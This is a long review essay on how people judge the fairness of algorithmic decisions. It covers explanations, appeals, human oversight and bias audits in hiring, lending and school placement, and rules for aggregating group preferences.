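Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people to choose a diet for their mother, who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten who read empty explanations did, as did four of the ten who read real ones. For most questions about trust, the median answer on a five-point scale was 3 without explanations and 4 with empty ones.

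These results are only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One was that the recommended meal would give people the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. That is a bad reason, but it includes a promise of the best result, and some participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for their mother.

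The German experiment is a better test. The empty formula helped automated decisions about a quarter as much as giving the cause did, and human decisions almost half as much. Other researchers have found a similar difference. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which an empty explanation increased trust if it seemed to come from a human but not if it seemed to come from a machine. In another, by Lee and colleagues, empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. People may assume that an official who mentions the regulations has at least consulted them.

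Some of the benefit of real explanations may likewise have little to do with their content. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explaining a police algorithm's recommendations increased trust whatever form the explanation took. They suggest that citizens may respond to the effort the government makes. This fits the group-value account, in which people look for signs that an authority takes them seriously.

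Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people who liked an explanation had learned from it. In their study, 189 Americans practised choosing the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the state pension. One group saw only the right answers. Another also read empty explanations, for example that the best age would bring the most benefits in the long run. A third read useful ones, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

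People with useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. But the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the program that wrote them. Empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation at all. Satisfaction with the session depended more on how well people did on the test, much as fairness ratings depend on whether people get a favorable decision.

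### Why a better rating can mean a worse explanation

These findings make it risky for an operator to aim for perceived fairness. Suppose the city tests different letters and keeps the one that gets the best ratings for the least effort. It could end up adding the empty formula, which raised ratings by 0.30 points in the German experiment, to every automated refusal. That would not help the mother notice that the city had recorded the wrong address.

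The same target would discourage honest explanations of bad rules. If the city's program favours the friends of councillors, a good explanation should make people think less of it. The paper on fake news warnings describes earlier research in which explanations taught people more about an algorithmic system but could lower their opinion of its correctness and fairness. Those explanations failed if the goal was perceived fairness, but they may have worked well if the goal was to inform people.

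Supporters of explanations can reply that researchers can test an explanation's content separately from the reassurance it gives. Eiband and colleagues propose comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. By this measure, the specific reasons in the German experiment did much more than reassure people. Stating the cause raised ratings of automated decisions by 0.92 points more than the empty formula did, which is about three-quarters of its total effect. For human decisions, the difference was 0.43 points, about half of the total effect.

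This is good evidence that people don't accept an explanation just because it contains the word "because", but it doesn't show that they can tell a true reason from a false one. Participants couldn't check whether the daycare centres were really full, so a detailed lie would presumably have raised their ratings just as much.

A stricter test would measure what people can do with an explanation, as the pension experiment did. The city could put a wrong distance or a missing sibling in half of a set of sample letters and count how many volunteers notice. It could also ask volunteers what change would have got the child a place. A letter that improves ratings but not performance on these tasks reassures people without helping them understand the decision.

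### Can the explanations themselves be unfair?

A specific and convincing explanation may still misdescribe how a program reached its decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish faithful explanations, which show how a system actually worked, from merely plausible ones. If the city ranks families by siblings and distance, it can easily give each mother a faithful explanation. But if it uses a large neural network, even specialists may not be able to follow the calculation, and the city may need another program to estimate which facts mattered.

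An operator can use explanations to make an unfair program look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a review of more than 300 publications, describes "fairwashing", in which someone builds a fair-looking substitute for the real program to satisfy an auditor who relies on explanations. Researchers have also manipulated SHAP and LIME, two widely used explanation methods, so that their explanations hid discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no explanation generated after the fact, without access to the program's inner workings, can certify that the program reasons fairly.

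They also consider whether different social groups get the same explanations. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their social group, and both get the loan. The program gives more weight to debt for one applicant and to income for the other. Comparing who got loans would reveal nothing wrong, but the explanations would encourage the two groups to manage their money differently.

To define fair explanations, Popoola and Sheppard compare people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision. Let X<sub>rel</sub> stand for these relevant characteristics, A for a person's social group and E for the explanation. Explanations are fair if, for any two groups a and b, any relevant characteristics x and any set S of possible explanations,

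P(E ∈ S | X<sub>rel</sub> = x, A = a) = P(E ∈ S | X<sub>rel</sub> = x, A = b).

In other words, people with the same relevant characteristics should be equally likely to get each kind of explanation, whatever group they belong to. Suppose immigrant and native-born families live equally far from the daycare centre and are alike in every other relevant way. The city fails this test if it mostly tells the immigrant families that they live too far away, which they can't easily change, and the native-born families that they should apply earlier next time, which they can easily do.

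The formula does not specify which characteristics are relevant. A city that counts parents' working hours as relevant may give mothers and fathers different explanations and still pass the test, although critics could object that it should not use working hours at all. Giving everyone the same explanation is not enough either, because a letter in official German could pass the test and still be useless to parents who read German poorly. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for groups' equal ability to understand explanations and act on them.

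Fairness ratings are unlikely to reveal such differences, because each mother sees only her own letter. She may find it clear and considerate without knowing that other families got more useful advice. Detecting the differences would require comparing letters from many families.

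## What do human involvement, appeals and audits add?

A mother who spots a wrong distance in the city's daycare letter still needs somebody to correct it. The city could have an official make the decision, let her appeal, or pay outsiders to check the program for bias. When researchers asked job seekers to choose between hiring systems, having a human decision-maker affected their choices most. An appeal mattered a little over half as much, and a bias audit about a quarter as much. Job seekers valued an appeal as much in accurate systems as in error-prone ones, so they seem to want it for more than correcting mistakes. But under one of the arrangements they liked best, no human would see the applications that the program had rejected.

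### What job seekers chose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Three-quarters of them said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which of the two they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomised six features independently:

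- who decides: AI alone, a human who chooses among the applicants that AI has let through, or a human who gets suggestions from AI
- how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10, 20 or 30 per cent
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human will review a rejection again (an appeal)
- whether the system has an independent bias audit

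Most earlier experiments held accuracy fixed or asked people to judge decisions about someone else. In this experiment, systems with an appeal were on average as accurate as those without one, so accuracy alone could not explain a preference for appeals.

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | +0.285 |
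| AI screens and then a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 |

Respondents chose 57.9 per cent of the systems with an appeal and 42.3 per cent of those without one. The difference is the 0.156 in the table. It does not mean that 15.6 per cent of job seekers want an appeal, or that most do, because a minority with strong feelings can shift the average.

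Putting a human in charge moved choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points, but an employer can't infer from this how many extra mistakes a job seeker would accept to have a human decide. The comparison also depends on the range of error rates used. If the systems had wrongly rejected between 1 and 3 per cent of qualified applicants, accuracy would presumably have affected choices much less.

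An appeal still had an effect when a human already made the decision. The effect was 0.025 higher in those systems, but this small difference disappeared when the researchers used another standard statistical model.

The audit may have come last because a rejected applicant cannot use it. It compares groups, and a system can treat men and women alike while making many mistakes about both. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but it does not require employers to offer such a process. The city therefore requires the feature that job seekers valued least of those tested. Audits are still useful because they can reveal discrimination that no applicant could detect from a single rejection.

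Wang and colleagues also asked whether employers have the right to use AI to make hiring decisions, which is close to what perceived legitimacy means here. The average answer was 2.85 on a five-point scale, lower than respondents' intention to apply to such employers (3.24). About 8 per cent doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. An employer with many applicants therefore can't assume that they all accept its selection method.

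### Do people want an appeal only to correct mistakes?

Suppose 100 qualified people apply for jobs, and half of those wrongly rejected win on appeal. Appeals then correct five mistakes if the system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the applicants, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30 per cent. A job seeker who cared only about correcting mistakes should therefore value an appeal about three times as much in the less accurate system. But if an appeal matters because it shows that the employer takes applicants seriously, as the group-value account suggests, its value need not rise with the error rate.

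Among systems that wrongly rejected 10 per cent, offering an appeal made a system 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen. This estimated effect differed by 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates.

A tiny estimate like this could mean that error rates do not affect the value of an appeal, or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect. Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to tell these apart. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then calculated a 90 per cent confidence interval for each feature, which is roughly the range of changes that the data do not rule out. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05, the test supports the claim that any change is negligible.

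| Feature | Change in its effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10 to 30 per cent | 90 per cent confidence interval | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

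The result for appeals is the most convincing. Even the top of the interval, 0.022, is only about a seventh of the appeal's average effect, far below the threefold increase in the example. The bound was generous for the audit, whose whole effect was only 0.068 and could have risen by almost half and still passed the test. An audit for bias is also a poor test of the theory, because it concerns who suffers from mistakes more than how many there are.

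The effect of human involvement did not grow with the system's error rate, as it should have if people valued humans for correcting errors. It was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. The researchers don't conclude that people want humans less as errors rise, because the effect fell only at the highest rate and the drop was not significant in their other statistical model. If the drop is real, respondents may have blamed the human, since the error rate described the whole system and a human with the final say had not prevented those errors.

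These results count against the simplest version of the instrumental account, but they don't rule out other versions. The researchers told respondents that a human would review a rejection again but not how well such reviews worked. A respondent might reasonably expect a careless employer to handle appeals carelessly too, which would make each appeal less useful when more people needed one. Respondents may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Appealing in the survey required nothing of respondents, whereas real appeals take time and effort and may fail.

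A job seeker can also want an appeal for selfish reasons unrelated to mistakes. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people want control over a decision to improve their chances of a good result, and that they prefer human reviewers because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Such an applicant would want an appeal even if the system never made mistakes, because an appeal offers a second chance at the job. Most applicants for a popular job will be rejected however accurate the selection is, so the appeal's value would stay much the same at every error rate, as it did in the experiment, even if nobody cared about respect.

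In their preregistration, Wang and colleagues contrasted instrumental motives with non-instrumental ones. In the paper, they use the narrower term "error correction", which better describes what they tested. A stricter experiment would give respondents the success rates of appeals, separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. If people still wanted an appeal they knew had never changed a result, respect would be a much more likely explanation.

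### How much of the decision does a human have to make?

The job seekers could not choose a system without AI, and they did not learn how carefully the human looked at each application. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied both. They recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace to read about three public decisions: where the police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where the government should settle refugees. In each case, the decision-maker needed a prediction, such as a pupil's chance of graduating.

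Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions. In one, officials made both the prediction and the decision. In another, an algorithm made both and nobody could override it. In the two mixed procedures, an algorithm made a prediction and officials made the final decision. The officials either always did their own analysis as well, or usually relied on the algorithm and did their own analysis only in some cases. Participants did not know the result of any decision. The table shows participants' average fairness rating for each procedure, on a scale from 1 to 7.

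| Procedure | All three decisions | Police searches | School admissions | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, and a human always does an analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, and a human sometimes does an analysis | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Overall, participants rated the algorithm with full human analysis as the fairest of the four procedures, ahead of a human alone. They rated the algorithm alone as the least fair. All four average ratings were above the middle of the scale, and the highest and lowest differed by only 0.56 points.

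Participants preferred the combination to a human alone in large part because they believed it would be more accurate. They rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human, even though they thought it was about as accurate. In Chen and colleagues' court stories, by contrast, doubts about accuracy explained more of the gap than anything else they measured, so the reason for disliking full automation may vary with the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's result fits better with the choices of the job seekers, who also wanted a human for reasons that the error rate did not capture.

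Occasional human analysis scored about as well overall as a human alone, which the researchers take as a sign that people accept moderate delegation to a machine. The school results support this less, because occasional analysis scored 0.29 points lower there than a human admissions board, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were similar partly because participants gave such low ratings to police officers who decided alone. The researchers suggest that these ratings reflect lost trust in the police after repeated abuses. They also note that a board made the school decision while a single official made the others, which may have raised the human score in the school case.

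Participants also gave less credit to a limited human role than the job seekers did. An official who sometimes did an analysis added 0.20 points to the rating of the algorithm alone, about a third of the 0.56 points added by an official who always did one. For the job seekers, a human who saw only the applicants whom AI had let through was worth 0.257, or 90 per cent as much as a human who decided on every application, even though no human sees the applicants whom AI screens out. The preference for a human who saw every application did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common.

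The job seekers may have expected to pass the screening, or they may have read "human decides" without working out which applications the human would see. In the study of public decisions, the description stated how often the official looked. People may therefore discount a weak human role when a description makes the weakness obvious. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this. For example, one measured choices about respondents' own applications, while the other measured ratings of public policies.

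### An appeal or a supervisor for a refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a benefit from appeals but none from human oversight. They asked 267 people to read a story about a bank refusing Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. The decision was fully automatic in half of the stories, and in the other half a bank employee checked decisions in which the program had low confidence.

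The researchers also varied what Kim could do next. Some participants read that no appeal was possible. Others read that Kim could object and send new information, which the same system would assess. In the remaining stories, Kim could ask a person who had not worked on the case to make a new decision from the original information. Participants then answered seven questions about procedural fairness, such as whether Kim could express a view and whether the process was free of bias.

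Both kinds of appeal raised the average rating by similar amounts. Oversight made no detectable difference, and in a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Further analysis suggested that oversight slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias, perhaps because participants thought employees would bring their own prejudices.

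Part of the benefit of appeals follows almost by definition, because one of the seven questions concerned correctability, which is what an appeal provides. Appeals raised the answers to that question most. They also made participants think Kim had more of a say, but still not much. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a new person would decide.

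In their own words, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read that an employee was already checking decisions. Some wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone at the bank, and an employee who checks files unseen would not satisfy them. The absence of an effect therefore does not mean that participants were indifferent to human involvement. Forty-seven participants praised the speed of a process without people in it.

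Wang and colleagues think their results differ because the human in their study made the decision, while Kim's bank employee only supervised. That is plausible, and a forced choice between two systems also draws more attention to each feature than rating one story does. Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a human supervised every decision, and it also found no evidence that fairness ratings improved.

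Appeals don't always help either. Yurrita and colleagues describe another experiment, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of the appeal designs made people think a decision was fairer. How an appeal works may matter more than whether one is offered. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2022 study by Lyons and others found that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out.

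### Would the same features help with school places?

An employer's jobs are limited, like the school's 40 tutoring places, but a job seeker who dislikes one employer's system can apply to another. Families usually have only one school district and one city hall. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people who cannot apply elsewhere. An appeal could easily matter more to someone with no other option, though it could also seem less valuable if the same authority runs the program and hears the appeal.

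The bigger difficulty is that one applicant's successful appeal can affect the others. A bank that grants Kim a loan on appeal can usually still lend to the next customer, but a school that has given out all 40 places must take one back or pay for a forty-first, unless it kept some in reserve. The job seekers chose systems for themselves, and nobody asked them whether other applicants should be able to appeal. A mother whose son got the last place might want an appeal for her own family but object to one for the family just below him on the list.

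An appeal limited to factual errors would be easier to defend to her. If the school recorded another child's reading score wrongly, correcting it applies the same rule to both children. An appeal that lets parents plead their case would favour those who plead well, as letters to the head teacher do. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that people affected by public AI systems wanted help from others in understanding a decision, support in contesting it and a proper assignment of responsibility for it. A complaint form on a website offers none of these, and the parents who most need help are the least likely to use the form well.

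The opt-out would be even harder to transfer. If half the families asked the head teacher to judge their children and half left it to the program, the school would have to divide its places between two groups assessed in different ways. Two pupils with the same record could get different decisions because their parents chose differently, which violates Leventhal's criterion of consistency.

The preference for human involvement is more likely to carry over. It appeared in school admissions, where places are also scarce. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want each procedure used for a decision about themselves and for decisions about the public, and the answers did not seem to differ. But participants were imagining both situations, and none were responding to news that their own child had missed out on a place.

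### Does a human check correct anything?

If a city official approves a program's decisions without looking at the files, the oversight is nominal, and critics object that it reassures people without protecting them. Wang and colleagues make a similar point, citing research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were supposed to check. They also cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova, which found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

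Reviewers who depart from an algorithm's advice can introduce their own bias. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe research on bail in which people were more likely to depart from the advice to the disadvantage of black defendants and to the advantage of white ones.

Experts don't necessarily follow an algorithm's recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective college, where reviewers saw one of two equally defensible scores for an applicant. There was little evidence that the score they saw affected the admission decision. The reviewers, who also had essays, recommendation letters and background information, certainly exercised real judgment, but they may have given the score little weight. An official who has only a score and a few minutes for each file might behave quite differently.

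Fairness ratings cannot distinguish real from nominal oversight, because participants knew only what the researchers told them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that the official usually relied on the algorithm alone. A city with the same practice would more likely announce that an official has the final say, since that would also be true and would sound better to the public.

The city could test whether its official corrects errors by putting 20 files with wrong distances among the real ones and counting how many she catches. Counting the decisions she changes is not enough, because a low number could mean either that the program is accurate or that she approves everything. The city could test appeals in the same way, and also check how often they succeed because the decision was wrong rather than because the parent was persuasive.

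Few organisations seem to ask such questions when they call for human review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of policy submissions, found that many recommended existing channels such as complaints procedures and ombudsmen, but few considered whether these would work for algorithmic decisions. Institutions designed those channels for human errors and biases, and a program's mistakes can be harder to see from a single case file.

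In Johnson and Zhang's survey, a faulty tutoring algorithm passed over pupils who had moved often. A parent who appealed might get a tutor for her own child, but the program would still pass over the others. A reviewer who looked only at the school's records would see nothing wrong, because the grades the program lacked would be missing from those records too. An audit could find the fault by comparing recommendations for children who had moved with those for children who had not, though job seekers wanted audits less than any other feature.

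## Which rules for combining many people's preferences are seen as fair?

People tend to favour rules that leave nobody with a very bad result. But they disagree about what else a fair rule should do, and they judge a rule largely by its results. This makes it hard to agree on a rule, because reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

### One set of votes, three winners

Suppose 100 people share an AI assistant and have to decide how it should handle medical questions. Under policy A, it answers every question in full. Under policy B, it gives general information and advises people to see a doctor. Under policy C, it declines to answer and gives the number of a clinic. Forty people rank the policies A, B, C. Another 35 rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25 rank them B, C, A.

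Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with 40 votes against 35 for C and 25 for B.

Instant runoff removes the policy with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. B has the fewest, so its 25 votes move to C, which then beats A 60 to 40.

Borda scoring gives a policy 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a third. A gets 40 × 2 = 80 points. C gets 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 95. B gets 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 125 and wins.

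| Rule | Winner | What the operator could tell the losers | What the losers could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | "More people put A first than any other policy." | "Sixty of us put it last." |
| Instant runoff | C | "Between the last two policies, 60 people preferred C." | "Sixty-five of us prefer B to C, and you threw B out first." |
| Borda | B | "Nobody ranked B last." | "Only 25 people put it first, and you decided what a second place is worth." |

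The complaint about Borda is partly justified. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point and a second place is worth s. A then scores 40, B scores 25 + 75s and C scores 35 + 25s. All three policies score 40 at s = 0.2. A wins below that value, as under plurality (s = 0), and B wins above it, as under Borda (s = 0.5). An operator who had seen the rankings could get any of the three results from a respectable rule, which is a reason to choose the rule before anyone sees the votes.

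There is still a good case for B. Nobody gets their last choice if B wins, whereas 60 people do if A wins and 40 do if C wins. B would also beat either rival in a two-way vote, by 60 to 40 against A and 65 to 35 against C. But rankings don't show how much people care. If A's supporters have long illnesses and use the assistant every day, while the others hardly ever ask it about medicine, A's supporters could reasonably call B unfair.

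### When a proof of fairness isn't enough

An operator can ask people to put numbers on their preferences to show how much they care. Fair division algorithms use these numbers to divide goods or chores, and mathematicians have proved that the results meet formal standards of fairness. However, *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) found that 30 per cent of participants thought their own share was less than fair, and 36 per cent thought the same of the group's division. The algorithms did not account for generosity or people's different ideas of fairness, and participants made mistakes when turning their preferences into numbers.

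In a second experiment, Lee and Baykal compared computed divisions with divisions that groups reached by discussion. People rated the computed divisions as less fair, though this depended on how much power they had in the group and how much they knew about programming.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, then tested whether explaining the algorithm and letting the group overrule it would help. They recruited 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven to divide and take home snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each. Each person spread points over the items, and the website Spliddit calculated who got what.

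Spliddit's algorithm looks for the division with the largest product of everyone's points. Suppose one division gives two people bundles that they value at 900 and 200 points, and another gives them bundles worth 550 and 500. The algorithm picks the second because its product is larger (275,000 against 180,000), even though its sum is smaller (1,050 against 1,100). In larger groups, it also guarantees each person at least three-quarters of her maximin share, which is what she could be sure of getting if she sorted the goods into bundles and chose last.

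Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7 at three stages. At first they saw only who got what. They then read a step-by-step account of the rule and saw a table of everyone's points and totals. Finally, each person could try out other divisions on the screen, and the group discussed whether to change the result.

| Average rating | Result only | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
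|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Own share, 44 people who first rated it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's division, everyone | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |
| Group's division, 28 people who first rated it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's division, the other 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

The rows for everyone, which are weighted averages of the rows below them, show that the explanation made little difference overall. It seems to have pleased the people who were unhappy and disappointed the people who were happy, but some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give a very high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has changed. The interviews are better evidence that the explanation had both effects.

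Participants said that the explanation of the rule didn't by itself convince them that the result was fair. The table of points changed more minds. One participant felt sorry for someone who got two unappealing items, until the table showed how much that person had wanted them. A woman who thought she had received too much wondered if the other person had given it all to her because she was a woman, but then saw that the other person had wanted only a few kinds of item.

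The same table also showed participants that the results were unequal. People who got their first choice had assumed that everyone else had too, and some thought less of the result when they found out otherwise. In one group, two people spread their points across more items and got two items each, while a third put his on fewer items and got only one. Another participant had no objection to the rule when he read it, but after seeing the uneven totals he decided that a fair rule should reduce the gap between the highest and the lowest.

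Seeing the points also changed whom people blamed. Twelve participants blamed a bad result on whoever had entered the numbers rather than on the algorithm. That may be right if the algorithm is good, but an operator with a bad one could publish everyone's inputs and let the losers blame themselves or each other.

### Why did the power to change the result help?

Ratings rose most at the last stage, although only about five of the 23 groups (22 per cent) changed anything. Some participants tried other divisions, found that each made somebody worse off, and concluded that the algorithm had done as well as anyone could. Others learned something in the discussion that wasn't reflected in the points. When one woman explained that she wanted an item for her flight, another participant thought she should obviously have it. Participants also valued offers of help that came to nothing. One who missed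 out on her favourite item was glad that someone had offered her two others, though she didn't want them.

However, the numbers also discouraged generosity. In one group, a person wanted to give her only item to someone who valued it more and was happy to take it. When a third member pointed out that the giver's total would fall sharply, the recipient became uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. Seven participants found it hard to complain because, according to the table, they had done well.

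The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the power to change the result. All the groups went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined that power with a discussion, which is a form of voice. Discussing the result might have helped just as much even if nobody could change it. The stakes were also low, at a few dollars' worth of food.

A discussion among seven people is also hard to scale up. Lee and colleagues suggest that members of an online group could share alternative divisions and vote on them. But the group would then need a voting rule, which again raises the choice between plurality, instant runoff and Borda.

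### What lay people choose from a menu of rules

Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, asked 39 students, researchers and professionals to choose among five algorithms for allocating 34 coursework topics to 34 students. Those 34 students had rated each topic by how happy they would be to get it. Some algorithms had a single aim, such as maximizing the students' total happiness, making the least happy student as happy as possible, or reducing the differences between students. Others combined these aims.

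Participants first saw only graphs and tables of what each algorithm did with real students' ratings. They chose one or more favourites, discussed their choices, and chose again after reading how each algorithm worked. The algorithm that Webb and colleagues associate with maximising total satisfaction came first both times, with 27 choices before participants knew the rules and 24 after. Reading the rules did little to change the order of the algorithms.

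The other four algorithms still got almost half of the choices. Those that combined several aims became more popular in the second round. The new information may have caused this, but participants had also just heard each other's arguments. Some participants without a technical background needed a lot of help, and one said that the first questionnaire made "no sense to me whatsoever".

In a follow-up, Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, collected 106 responses from postgraduates and professionals. A university had to allocate 48 places on optional courses to 48 students, and participants chose among these rules:

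- students with the best grades choose first
- the largest total happiness
- the best possible result for the least happy student
- the largest total happiness, with more weight for students with better grades
- the best possible minimum for everyone, and then the largest total happiness weighted by grades

The two rules that guaranteed everyone a minimum got 77 per cent of the choices, and the two that only maximised a total got 17 per cent. This preference held when the researchers replaced the optional courses with medical specialisms, which would shape the students' careers. Participants were about evenly split on whether grades should count at all for optional courses, but they were more willing to favour students with good grades for specialisms.

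The algorithm that participants favoured in the first study seems to have maximised a total, which is hard to reconcile with the follow-up. The researchers offered different algorithms in the two studies and illustrated them with different data, so participants may have been reacting to the graphs more than to any principle. One participant in the first study defended the favoured algorithm by saying that getting a project you don't much like isn't "that big of a deal".

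Long follow-up discussions brought people no closer to agreement. Those who wanted to reward merit and those who saw grades as a product of wealth and class had incompatible ideas of fairness. Austrian participants mostly rejected any use of grades, citing their school system's principle of leaving no one behind. The respondents were well educated and were judging how to allocate places to other people, so the general public or the students themselves might choose differently.

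Participants found it easier to name an unfair rule than a fair one. An operator could therefore start by asking people which rules they refuse to accept. Many of the 100 people sharing the assistant might reject any rule that can choose a policy most of them rank last, as plurality does here. That would leave instant runoff and Borda, and people who care most about protecting the worst off would presumably prefer Borda's result. But this goes beyond the evidence, because students dividing up courses each get a different one, while everyone sharing an assistant gets the same policy.

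### How a yardstick changes the verdict

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tested whether guidance would change which measure people chose for judging whether a result is fair. In March 2024, 109 students of science and technical subjects in a Zurich laboratory read about an employment agency that used a program to predict which job seekers would find work after coaching, and coached those people. The program produced better results for white job seekers than for Black ones.

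Each student chose one of four ways to compare the two groups:

- accuracy: the share of people for whom the program predicts correctly
- equality of opportunity: the share who get coaching among those it would help into a job
- statistical parity: the share of all job seekers who get coaching
- true positives: the share of all job seekers who get coaching and then find a job

About half of the students picked from this list without help. The others answered two questions that determined their measure. They first decided who benefits from coaching: everyone who gets it, only those who then find a job, or everyone the program classifies correctly. They then decided whether to compare all job seekers or only those who could find a job after coaching. All the students then calculated the gap between the groups on their measure and rated the fairness of the allocation from 1 to 7.

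The table shows the results. The numbers in both columns of choices are calculated from the paper's totals for each measure and the guided students' answers it reports.

| Measure | Gap between groups | Chosen without guidance (54 students) | Chosen with guidance (55 students) | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 points | 19 | 6 | 4.20 |
| Equality of opportunity | 9 points | 17 | 31 | 3.44 |
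| Statistical parity | 21 points | 14 | 8 | 2.95 |
| True positives | 23 points | 4 | 10 | 2.50 |

The guidance clearly changed the choices. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the increased use of true positives, which they report as statistically significant, with a z-score of 3.28. But a standard test of their counts, 10 students out of 55 against 4 out of 54, gives a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The larger change was from accuracy to equality of opportunity.

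Even that change may not mean that the guidance persuaded anyone, because the layout of the questions could have produced much of it. The two questions allowed six combinations of answers, and three led to equality of opportunity. Students who answered at random would therefore have reached that measure half the time, and 56 per cent of the guided students did. The researchers found that the guided choices as a whole were statistically indistinguishable from random answers.

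Guidance made no detectable difference to how fair the students found the allocation. They were all judging the same allocation, but they tended to rate it as less fair when the gap on their chosen measure was larger. In the researchers' analysis, an extra 10 points of gap went with a rating about 0.64 lower. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the measure, because each measure came with only one gap and the students chose their own measure. But the pattern in the table is regular, and it suggests that an operator could make a rule look fairer just by publishing the measure with the smallest gap. Kandul and colleagues warn that others could use guidance like theirs to manipulate people.

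About two-thirds of the unguided students also guessed that the measure they had chosen was the most popular. The Swedes in Esaiasson and colleagues' vignette experiment likewise tended to think that most citizens agreed with them. If the people sharing the assistant make the same assumption, many of them will be surprised to lose under any rule, and some may suspect that the operator miscounted.

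### Films, flats and city budgets

Software that recommends a film or restaurant to a group of friends has to combine their tastes, and its designers have tried many rules for doing so. Suppose four friends rate one film 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 3, 3, 4 and 3. A rule that adds up the ratings picks the first film, by 16 to 13. The "least misery" rule, which uses only each film's lowest rating, picks the second. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations* (2025) separates rules that use everyone's ratings from "borderline" rules that filter some of them out. Under least misery, the high ratings that three of the friends gave the first film have no effect on the result. Those friends may find this harder to accept than a simple sum, even if they agree that nobody should have to watch a film they hate.

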